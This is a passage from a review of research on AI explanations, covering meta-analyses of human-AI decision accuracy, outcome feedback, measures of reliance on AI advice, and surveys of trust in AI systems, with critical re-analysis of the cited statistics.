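| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| With displayed confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| Without displayed confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The supplement's p-values for these estimates do not match the intervals, apparently because they are misaligned by a few rows, so the intervals are safer to rely on. The p-values would wrongly suggest that only the experiments without explanations fell significantly short.

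This result is good evidence against a large average benefit from explanations, but weak evidence against a small one. The difference between having and not having explanations is −0.04, with a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.2 if the two averages were independent. Some experiments contributed to both averages, so the true interval is probably narrower, but it would still easily include a gain as small as the 0.09 that Haag found over AI-only support.

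Vaccaro and colleagues' result on explanations comes from comparing different experiments. Nobody assigned explanations at random across the 106 experiments, and researchers may add them mostly to tasks where people struggle to judge the AI. If so, the comparison could hide a real benefit. A single yes-or-no category also covers everything from highlighted words to counterfactuals, so the effects of helpful and harmful explanations could cancel out. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the effect of explanations to depend on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

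They nevertheless suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations and displayed confidence. This is reasonable advice about where a large average gain is likely to come from, but a less convincing reason to stop asking when explanations help, because the test was not designed to measure that.

### The missing feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the poor average result for people working with AI comes from experiments in which people have little chance to learn. For example, an explanation might show a participant that a classifier relied on someone's education to predict their income. To find out whether predictions made on that basis tend to be right, the participant needs outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after each case. The participant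 can then gradually learn which predictions to overrule.

Berger and colleagues re-coded all 74 papers from the meta-analysis and found that outcome feedback is rare. Only 10 papers had any condition with it, accounting for 98 of the 370 effect sizes. It may be even rarer in the wider field, since a survey by Lai and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues cite, found it in only 6 of 124 studies. The experiments are also short, with a median of 30 cases. At the income classifier's 84% accuracy, a participant would see about five mistakes, which is very few for learning when the AI fails.

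Berger and colleagues used Bayesian model averaging to compare studies with and without feedback. This method fits many models with different assumptions about, for example, whether feedback makes a difference and whether publication bias distorts the results, while an ordinary analysis uses one set of assumptions. The final estimate gives more weight to models that account better for the data.

The result's Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour models with an effect over models without one. If both kinds of model start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of 21 raises the probability of an effect from 50% to about 95%. The result also has a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the models and starting assumptions are sound.

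Across all studies, the Bayes factor for feedback was only 2.4, which would raise the probability of a difference from 50% to about 70%. The pattern was much stronger among only the studies with explanations. The table shows the estimated synergy and the number of effect sizes behind each estimate.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **With explanations** | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), from 24 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), from 148 |
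| **Without explanations** | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), from 74 | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), from 124 |

Among studies with explanations, those with feedback did better than those without it by 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21. Among studies without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favours no difference between studies with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

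The negative result for explanations without feedback is solid, since it rests on 148 effect sizes and its interval is entirely below zero. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is much weaker. Its interval includes zero, and its 24 effect sizes come from only four papers. In one of them, by Alufaisan and colleagues, people with both feedback and explanations still performed worse than the income classifier, so combining the two does not guarantee synergy.

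The estimates could also depend on how the papers were sorted. Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, even though Berger and colleagues report taking this coding from the original data. The unexplained difference of 30 is larger than the total number of effect sizes behind the positive estimate.

None of the 74 papers randomized whether people got feedback, so the groups with and without it may differ in other ways. To check this, Berger and colleagues added the original moderators to the analysis one at a time, alongside feedback, and the direction of the result stayed the same in all 12 models. This supports the direction of the result more than its size, and adjusting for one moderator at a time cannot rule out that a combination of them explains the result.

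The claim that feedback matters more when people see explanations also needs to be tested directly. Feedback is associated with a difference of 0.60 in studies with explanations and about 0.12 in studies without them, so the extra benefit would be about 0.5. Berger and colleagues analysed the two sets separately and did not report an interval for the extra benefit. A rough calculation from their published intervals gives −0.2 to 1.1, which is compatible with no extra benefit.

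Berger and colleagues found some direct evidence of learning in three datasets that recorded every answer. People came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time when they had useful signals about when it was right. Most of the feedback studies report only an average over all cases, which mixes early answers with later ones and would understate any improvement. Berger and colleagues describe their main results as correlational and call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

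### An experiment that varied both

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues had already randomized both explanations and feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024). They ran the experiment twice, recruiting 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 through Prolific. Almaatouq is also an author of the meta-analysis that Berger and colleagues criticise.

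Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages and ratings of each other, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. After judging 12 couples alone, they saw each couple again with an AI's estimate and could revise their answers. The first two couples were practice.

Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of six groups. A third of the people saw no explanation, a third saw a bar chart of which factors influenced the AI's predictions overall, and a third saw a chart of which factors influenced its prediction for the specific couple. Half of each third learned the real outcome after every revised estimate.

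The study's design is relevant to synergy, although the researchers did not set out to test it. All six groups had the same AI and the same couples, so the AI's own score was the same for every group. Because the AI was better than people at this task, anything that brings the human-AI pair closer to synergy has to reduce people's error.

In two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, explanations did not clearly reduce error. Feedback reduced it by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment (0.06 to 0.27), but by only 0.05 in the second, where the interval includes zero. There was no sign that feedback and explanations worked better together. In the first experiment, the interval for the extra reduction from combining feedback with the overall chart has an upper limit of about 0.13 standard deviations.

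That limit is less strict than it looks, because Ahn and colleagues measured the spread of individual estimates, while the meta-analyses use the spread of people's average scores, which is smaller. On the meta-analyses' scale, the limit could be as high as 0.4. The result therefore counts against an extra benefit of about 0.5, the figure from the re-analysis, but not against a moderate one.

Feedback made people move further towards the AI's estimate on average, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, but it also made their revisions more erratic. The share of revisions that went past the AI's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. In an exploratory analysis, people who had followed the AI and seen it do worse than their own first guess were more likely to go against it on later couples. Feedback therefore worked partly by making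 people overreact to single cases.

With only twelve couples, participants had little chance to learn anything better. The AI was about 79% accurate on data it had not seen in training, so a typical participant would have seen it fail two or three times. The feedback was also hard to interpret, because a couple declining a second date does not show that an estimate of 60% was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a few rounds of feedback do not make these charts useful, but it does not show whether people could learn to use explanations over hundreds of cases with clear right answers. Testing that would require randomly assigning both explanations and feedback over a much longer period.

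## Effects of explanations on reliance

People working with an AI can outperform it only if they overrule it at the right moments. Accuracy measures how well they did overall, but not whether they accepted too much or too little advice. Researchers therefore also measure reliance, or how far a person's decision follows the AI's advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Experimenters can observe both, whereas self-reported trust may not match what people do. Explanations are supposed to reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

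### Accepting more advice without judging it better

An explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone recognise a mistake. Suppose people follow right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. An explanation makes the AI more convincing and adds 8 points to both rates. On a task with two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice is right, so

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

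where a is the AI's accuracy, and r and w are the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice.

| AI's accuracy | People without the explanation | People with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| 50% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 30% | 59.0% | 55.8% |

The gap between r and w is 30 points with or without the explanation, so by this measure people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their accuracy still rises by 4.8 points with the best of the three systems, because most of the extra advice they accept is right. In general, if both rates rise by d, accuracy changes by (2a − 1)d, which is zero when the AI is right half the time and negative when it is right less often.

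The meta-analyses of accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help people judge advice. In Haag's meta-analysis, explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 0.9 points over AI-only support. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, people could gain that much by following both correct and incorrect advice 1.5 points more often, or by getting slightly better at telling the two apart.

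### One set of answers, several measures

Calculating r and w requires only the advice, the participant's final answer and the correct answer. Many experimenters also record the participant's answer before showing the advice, which shows whether the advice changed it.

In 100 cases from the example, the AI is right in 80. If people's first answers are right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right, they disagree with right advice in 24 cases and with wrong advice in 14. Without the explanation, they follow right advice in 64 cases, but they had already given the same answer in 56 of these and switched in only eight. They follow wrong advice in ten cases, six where they had already made the same mistake and four where they switched.

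| Measure | What it counts | Needs a first answer | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | No | 74% | 82% |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed | No | 50% | 58% |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected | No | 20% | 12% |
| Switching | Disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | Yes | 32% | 53% |
| Relative AI reliance | Own mistakes corrected after right advice | Yes | 33% | 60% |
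| Relative self-reliance | Own right answers kept despite wrong advice | Yes | 71% | 60% |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews all six measures, and *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes agreement and switching in much the same way. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed using relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together to measure appropriate reliance, meaning that people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

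Numerical estimates require another measure, the weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the AI's. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 45 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight cannot be calculated without a first estimate, or when that estimate equals the AI's. On a yes-or-no question, it can only be 0 or 1.

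Averaging these measures across studies would be meaningless. In the table, one explanation produces changes of 8 to 27 points, some up and some down, from the same answers. The measures can even lead to different conclusions about whether people's judgement improved. The gap between following right and wrong advice did not change, which suggests no improvement. But with the explanation, people adopt right advice in 27 more of every 100 disagreements and wrong advice in only 11 more, which suggests a clear improvement. The results differ because people's first answers already match right advice far more often than wrong advice. Few disagreements with right advice remain, so an eight-point rise in following it requires people to change their minds in a much larger share of them.

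If a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the AI's advice, its overreliance score also includes mistakes they would have made without the AI. In the example, people who never saw the advice would give the same wrong answer as the AI in six of the 20 cases where it was wrong, for an overreliance score of 30%.

Researchers don't agree on the terms either. Raees and Papangelis describe overreliance as blind agreement with incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one, as a share of all initial disagreements. With that formula, the 50% in the table would be 11%. Cabitza and colleagues, whose scheme the review also covers, use "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where people correct their own mistake after receiving right advice. Most other researchers would call this appropriate reliance.

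A person with good judgement can still have a high overreliance score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a benchmark that makes the best possible use of both their own prediction and the AI's. In the example, the AI is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, so someone with no other clue about who is right should always follow the AI. She would reach 80% accuracy, better than either group in the table, with an overreliance score of 100%.

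Asking people for their own answer before showing them an AI's advice can also change how they behave. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) summarises several experiments on this. Green and Chen found that people performed better with an AI's help when they had to answer first. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Explanations may therefore persuade people less in studies that ask for a first answer.

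### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

The best-known evidence that explanations make people accept more advice, good or bad, comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used AI systems much better than people at the task, so following the AI was a good strategy. For their own experiments, they chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone. Participants classified the beer and book reviews mentioned earlier, or answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test.

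| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People unaided (pilot study) | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Effect of explaining the AI's answer on people's accuracy when the AI was wrong | Fell | Rose by 5% | Fell |

The experiments had 1,626 participants, with about 100 in each condition. The AI-only groups saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw highlighted words that supported the answer or, for the law questions, a short written argument for it. Participants saw the advice before giving any answer of their own and learned the correct answer after each case.

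Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. Explaining the AI's answer generally raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and law questions when the AI was wrong. They concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness."

For the reviews, this split directly measures reliance. There are only two possible answers, so when the AI is wrong, people are right exactly when they reject its advice. The law questions have four options, so someone can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. Lower accuracy on those questions doesn't necessarily mean that more people followed the AI.

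Bansal and colleagues show only in charts how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations, but overall accuracy puts limits on both rates. In the AI-only group, people got 89% of beer reviews right, or 44.5 out of 50 on average. Even if they accepted all 42 right recommendations, they must have rejected at least 2.5 of the eight wrong ones, so they followed wrong advice at most 69% of the time. A similar calculation shows that they followed right advice at least 87% of the time.

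The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On book reviews, people who saw explanations were better at rejecting wrong advice, the opposite of the general claim. Each person saw only eight wrong recommendations, so chance alone could give individual scores a standard deviation of up to 18 points. With two groups of 100, the difference between them would then have a margin of error of about five points, and real differences between people would widen it. The rise on book reviews could therefore be due to chance, as could a fall of similar size on beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for overall accuracy but not for accuracy on wrong recommendations alone.

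They suggest that people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to distrust it. Participants' written comments fit this account, since 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the law questions. The comments also suggest why explanations did so little to help people spot mistakes. Among participants who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

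Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more sceptical when the AI was unsure. Their "adaptive" explanation highlighted the evidence for both answers on the half of the reviews where the AI was least confident. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so following both its right and wrong advice 10 percentage points less often would have lowered people's accuracy on those reviews by 4.4 points. Making people doubt the AI therefore doesn't help unless they doubt its mistakes more than its correct answers.

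### What the reviews conclude

Raees and Papangelis discuss seven earlier reviews of this literature, including a survey of AI reliance by Eckhardt and colleagues that covers work up to 2023. Bertrand and colleagues review how cognitive biases affect decisions made with AI explanations. Romeo and Conti review research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, and list explanations, expertise and knowledge of AI among the factors that influence it.

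Raees and Papangelis review experiments that measure appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance from people's behaviour. They began with 729 search results from 2018 onwards and kept 22 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2025. They mainly found that researchers have not settled on a common measure. Thirteen of the papers report overreliance, but only eight report underreliance. Ten report relative AI reliance, and nine of those also report relative self-reliance. These ten papers would be the easiest to combine, but five share two authors, He and Gadiraju, so they are not ten independent lines of research.

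In the review, seven studies found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect. These counts cover every kind of intervention, including second opinions and harder tasks. The review does not give separate counts for how explanations affected overreliance.

Raees and Papangelis also list common interventions with the studies behind them. They list one study of deductive-style explanations under positive results, four studies of example-based or feature-based explanations under no effect, and no type of explanation under negative effects. This count is rough and depends on how the reviewers sorted the papers. For example, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by Vasconcelos and colleagues appears under "cognitive effort" among the positive results and under "task difficulty" among the negative ones.

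These counts have the weaknesses of any vote counting, but they give little support to the common claim that explanations cause overreliance. Raees and Papangelis write that researchers have often reported this effect, but they cite only two papers, which share two authors. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is not among the 22. From this review, it is safer to say that the usual types of explanation have not reliably improved people's judgement of advice than that they usually make it worse.

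An explanation might persuade people without informing them because of biases described in the literature on cognition. One is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages anchoring, because it shows people the AI's answer and justification before they have had a chance to think. Another is that people tend to assume a speaker is truthful unless they have reason for suspicion, and a fluent justification gives them little. These accounts are plausible, but an experiment that records only final answers can't distinguish between them.

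### Opposing effects in recent experiments

Spillner and colleagues recorded each participant's first and final answers. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would complete their degrees or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or text. All three explanations gave the same information about which facts had influenced the prediction. The analysis covers 283 people.

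When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text explanation as with no explanation (2.0 to 21.7), and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart (1.2 to 20.7). Highlighting made no clear difference. Spillner and colleagues describe people as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, which overstates the effect because 6.5 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. By the model's estimates, the text roughly doubled the chance of switching for people without experience of AI, from about 36% to 79%.

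| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience of AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, experience of AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, experience of AI | 53% | 59% |

People without experience of AI switched to wrong advice nearly as often as to right advice when given text explanations, so the text seems to have persuaded them almost regardless of whether the advice was right. People with experience who saw the same kind of text accepted wrong advice much less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. With bar charts, even experienced people switched to wrong advice slightly more often than to right advice. An average over these groups would hide most of this variation.

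These comparisons are not very reliable. Spillner and colleagues were studying something else, and they report the figures in the table without testing the differences between the groups. The people with no explanation or with highlighting took part in the first round of the study, and those with text or bar charts took part in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers replaced scripted predictions with a trained model's, so the explanation was not the only difference between the groups. The rates for wrong advice are also based on only four of the 15 cases.

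People in the study may not have read the explanations closely. In the second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people shown it did not follow the instruction. In 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation. They took about half as long when the advice matched their first answer as when it differed. A long explanation may therefore persuade people partly by its presence, regardless of its content.

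Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for opposing effects of explanations within the same person. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. About half, chosen at random, also saw which features had influenced the prediction. The researchers altered some of the data given to the AI so that its predictions were wrong half the time. After the last car, participants rated how understandable and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

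The first of these ratings is perceived explainability, which Matschak and colleagues call perceived transparency. In their statistical model, among people who rated the AI equally competent and responsible, those who found it more understandable switched to wrong advice less often (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found the AI more understandable also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings were associated with more switches to wrong advice. These indirect associations add up to 0.43, so the total coefficient is 0.17. Matschak and colleagues conclude that understanding an AI's reasoning helps people reject bad advice but also inclines them to defer to the AI, and that the second effect is stronger.

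The conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not people's impressions of the AI. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so those who had often switched may have justified it by rating the AI as more competent. Perceived explainability and perceived competence are so closely correlated (0.77) that their effects are hard to separate. The evidence for the protective effect is also borderline (p = .045).

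The randomized comparison between people with and without explanations is more reliable, but it shows much less. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations switched to wrong advice about 0.3 more times over the 12 cars, and to right advice about 0.1 more times. With 200 people, both differences could easily be due to chance.

At least one recent experiment does not suggest that explanations make AI more persuasive. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that text explanations brought only a small, non-significant improvement in how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, while displaying the AI's confidence improved it significantly.

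### What a pooled estimate would need

There seems to be no published meta-analysis of how explanations affect overreliance or underreliance. Raees and Papangelis mention none in their account of earlier reviews, although one may exist elsewhere. Better reporting would make such a meta-analysis possible.

For tasks with two possible answers, each study would need to report how often people in the AI-only and explained-AI conditions followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. It would also need to report how much each rate varied from person to person and how strongly the two rates were correlated, because someone who tends to follow the AI will score high on both. An analyst could then pool explanations' effects on the two rates together, as medical researchers do with a diagnostic test's rates of true and false alarms, to see whether explanations increase the acceptance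 of right advice more than that of wrong advice. Readers could use the formula for accuracy to work out what this means for an AI that is right more or less often than those in the experiments.

Studies that record a first answer could report how often each combination of first answer, advice and final answer occurred in each condition. Researchers could calculate every measure in the table above from those counts, so they would not have to agree on one in advance. The simplest solution is to publish every participant's answers, as Bansal and colleagues did.

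Even with complete reporting, estimates of overreliance would be imprecise because participants see so few wrong recommendations. Each participant saw eight in the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues and about four in the study by Spillner and colleagues. Researchers can include more mistakes, as Matschak and colleagues did, but people may treat an AI that is wrong half the time very differently from one that is rarely wrong. Longer experiments would show participants more mistakes while keeping the AI fairly accurate, but would take more of each participant's time.

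## Effects of explanations on trust

Researchers usually measure trust in AI by asking people about it rather than observing what they do with the system's advice. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. In 24 of them, the only measure of trust was a questionnaire, on which participants might rate how reliable the system seemed.

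Self-reported trust of this kind is only weakly correlated with reliance. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled studies that recorded both people's attitude towards an AI and their behaviour with it. The average correlation was 0.26 (0.04 to 0.48), so stated trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. This gap is easy to miss because some researchers, including Ahn and colleagues, also use "trust" to mean the behaviour.

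### Showing an explanation and finding a system explainable

The claim that explanations build trust can rest on different kinds of evidence. Some researchers may randomly assign people to see explanations and find that they rate the system as more trustworthy than people who saw only its predictions. Others may ask all participants how explainable and how trustworthy they find a system, and find that the two ratings rise together. Neither result shows whether people's trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual reliability.

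*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) reports correlations between users' ratings of AI systems. In May and June 2026, 342 AI users in South Korea, most aged 20 to 30, each picked an AI system they had used and rated it on five-point scales. Trust correlated with perceived explainability at 0.53 and with perceived accuracy at 0.65. Rehman did not show participants any explanations, record which systems they chose or measure how well those systems worked.

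A correlation of 0.53 is compatible with explanations having no effect on trust at all. Suppose that both ratings partly reflect how much a person likes the system in general. If liking is the only thing they share, then

$$r_{ET}=\lambda_E\,\lambda_T$$

where λ_E and λ_T are the correlations of perceived explainability and trust with liking. Two values of 0.73 are enough to produce 0.53. Now suppose that a developer adds an explanation and people rate the system half a standard deviation higher on explainability, but like it no more than before. Their trust stays the same, so the effect of showing the explanation is zero. Yet the two ratings still correlate at 0.53 among the people who saw it, and also among those who did not.

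Trust can also affect how explainable a system seems. Someone who has had good answers from a chatbot for months may find its reasons convincing, or may not read them closely enough to notice the gaps. This is more likely when people choose their own system, because they tend to keep using systems they already trust.

Rehman's published correlations give some idea of which account fits. Among people who consider their systems equally accurate, perceived explainability and trust would correlate at only about 0.27, half the raw figure. A general favourable attitude probably matters too. In the survey, people's knowledge of AI technologies in general correlates at 0.55 with how accurate they consider the system they chose. Knowing about AI does not make a chatbot more accurate, although informed people may choose better systems or use them better.

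A habit of agreeing with every statement explains less. The survey cannot detect this habit directly because none of its items had reversed wording. But the habit would raise all the correlations by a similar amount, and the lowest, between knowledge of AI and reliance, is only 0.12. Rehman also ran a standard statistical check for distortion from using one questionnaire for everything. The data passed even though, by the same figures, the other seven scales predict about 65% of the variation in trust, so the check is lenient. Rehman therefore presents the results as associations between perceptions and makes no causal claims.

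### A common scale for correlations and mean differences

Surveys report correlations, while experiments usually report differences between group means. A standard formula converts a correlation into a mean difference in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The formula compares people one standard deviation above the average on the predictor with people one standard deviation below it. The two groups' expected trust differs by 2r standard deviations. The formula divides this difference by the standard deviation of trust among people with the same score on the predictor.

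In an experiment with two groups of equal size, d describes the effect of the treatment. In a survey, d compares people who find their system unusually clear with people who find it unusually obscure. Rehman's correlation of 0.53 converts to a d of 1.24, but showing an explanation may change perceived explainability far less than that contrast implies. The conversion makes the two kinds of result comparable in size, but it does not show that a survey correlation is a causal effect.

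### Meta-analyses of trust in robots and AI

The first meta-analyses of trust in machines were about robots and barely covered explanations. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found 29 relevant studies published between 1996 and 2010. They took 69 correlations from ten papers and 47 experimental effects from eleven. They excluded studies of automated decision aids, the systems most similar to the classifiers in most XAI experiments.

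Their additional search terms included false alarms, personality and workload, but not transparency or explanation, and they gave no pooled estimate for either of the last two. They sorted the influences on trust into features of the robot, the human and the environment. They then divided the robot's features into performance, such as reliability, and attributes, such as personality or resemblance to a human.

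| Influence on trust in robots | Correlation r (95% interval) | Experimental d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All influences | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 0.71, from two studies |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) |
| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | −0.02, from two studies |

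Performance ranks first in both columns, and its correlation of 0.34 converts to a d of 0.72, almost exactly the experimental figure. This agreement is limited evidence because one of the two figures depends on only two studies. For attributes, the correlation converts to a d of only 0.06, while experiments give 0.47. Correlations can therefore understate experimental effects as well as exaggerate them.

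The intervals are also too narrow. They match what sampling error alone would give, but sampling error explains only 5% of the variance among the correlations and 36% among the experimental effects. Allowing for differences between studies would widen the intervals to roughly 0.03 to 0.49 for the overall correlation and 0.4 to 1.0 for the experimental effect. It is fairly well established that robots' features affect trust, though the exact ranking remains uncertain.

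Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016), again including Hancock, later extended this work from robots to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*. *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* returned to robots and examined the kinds of risk people face when working with them. It mainly recommends improving robots' performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be, which fits the earlier ranking.

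Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Hancock extended this line of research to AI with a meta-analysis of 65 articles, first published in 2021. They again sorted influences on trust into those of the person, the AI and the context, and found that all three predict trust. The significant predictors include the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism, or how human it seems. They point out that some of the influences on trust have no bearing on how well the AI performs.

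### Transparency compared with performance

The most useful pooled estimate for transparency comes from Yu's doctoral thesis, which covers 104 articles and 592 effect sizes. Yu defines transparency as the extent to which an AI's operating rules and inner logic are apparent to the user. This includes both explanations of single predictions and general descriptions of how a system works. The search ended in April 2023, before most research on generative AI.

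Across all designs, transparency correlates with trust at 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31), or a d of 0.54. These correlations are slightly higher than the raw ones because Yu corrects them for measurement error. True correlations have an estimated standard deviation of 0.20, so about one setting in ten would show a negative relationship between transparency and trust if they follow a normal distribution. Among five features of the AI, transparency comes fourth:

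| Feature of the AI | Correlation with trust (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the information it gives | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.48) |
| Resemblance to a human | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.42) |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.53) |
| Transparency | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) |
| Performance | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) |

The order means little because most of these intervals overlap. Some factors outside the AI have much larger correlations, such as people's attitude to technology (0.65) and whether people important to them think they should use AI (0.57).

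Yu also separates correlational studies from experimental ones. Transparency and trust correlate at 0.47 (0.12 to 0.81) in the correlational studies, which is close to Rehman's figure but very imprecise. The correlation is 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) in the experimental studies. Because the overall average is 0.26, the experimental studies probably carry more than 90% of the weight.

The drop from 0.47 to 0.25 is consistent with shared attitudes inflating survey correlations. But a correlation of 0.25 is equivalent to a d of 0.52, much larger than the average accuracy gain of 0.09 that Haag found when explanations were added to AI support. Explanations seem to improve people's opinion of an AI more than they improve the decisions people make with it.

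The experimental figure is probably not a pure effect of showing people something, however. Yu also gives an "experimental" estimate for people's earlier experience with AI, which researchers can hardly assign at random. The label therefore seems to describe the study as a whole. An experimenter may have randomized the AI's appearance, say, and merely asked participants how transparent they found it. Any such results would bring the problems of survey correlations into the experimental average. (The numbers printed for earlier experience repeat those for transparency and are probably a copying error, since they do not fit the overall average for experience. The transparency figure does fit its own average.)

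Experimental studies also reverse the survey ranking of accuracy and explainability as predictors of trust. In Yu's experimental studies, performance correlates with trust at only 0.15, below transparency, whereas perceived accuracy was the stronger predictor in Rehman's survey. An experimental effect depends on how large a difference the researcher creates. Performance would look unimportant if a study compared an AI that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time, but not if the second AI were right only half the time. Rankings of predictors are therefore poor evidence about whether a developer should spend money on accuracy or on explanations.

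### The 90 studies pooled by Atf and Lewis

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is the meta-analysis that addresses explainability most directly, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for publications from 2017 to 2024 that mention both "explainability" and "trust", and kept 90 of 1,305. The meta-analysis deals mainly with non-generative AI. The random-effects correlation between explainability and trust is 0.196 (0.174 to 0.218), or a d of 0.40, with an I² of 78%. Atf and Lewis do not compare explainability with system performance or any other predictor.

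The paper also reports the same result as 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210 and a Z-value of 7.68. The interval and Z-value are inconsistent, because a Z-value that low would imply an interval about three times as wide. The first version is safer to use because it is consistent with the reported heterogeneity.

The larger problem is that it is unclear what the correlation measures. Atf and Lewis call explainability the independent variable, but they do not say whether a study had to show explanations to some of its participants or could just ask for ratings. They also do not separate experiments from surveys. They require statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers mostly report for multi-item questionnaires, so their selection may favour surveys.

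They also say that 60 of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They had excluded qualitative studies without statistical results, so these 30 presumably reported some, but the paper does not explain how they got a correlation from an interview study. Seventeen of the 90 studies focused on data governance and ethics, where it is not obvious what would count as more or less explainability.

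The average correlation of 0.196 would describe neither experiments nor surveys if it mixed ineffective explanations in experiments with strong correlations in surveys. A rough test suggests that the published heterogeneity is too small for such a mix. If the true correlation were zero in experiments and 0.5 in surveys, surveys would need about 39% of the weight to produce this average, and the true correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. The published τ² of 0.009 gives a standard deviation of only 0.095. With that standard deviation, if experiments and surveys each made up half of the sample, their averages could differ by at most about 0.19, for example 0.10 and 0.29.

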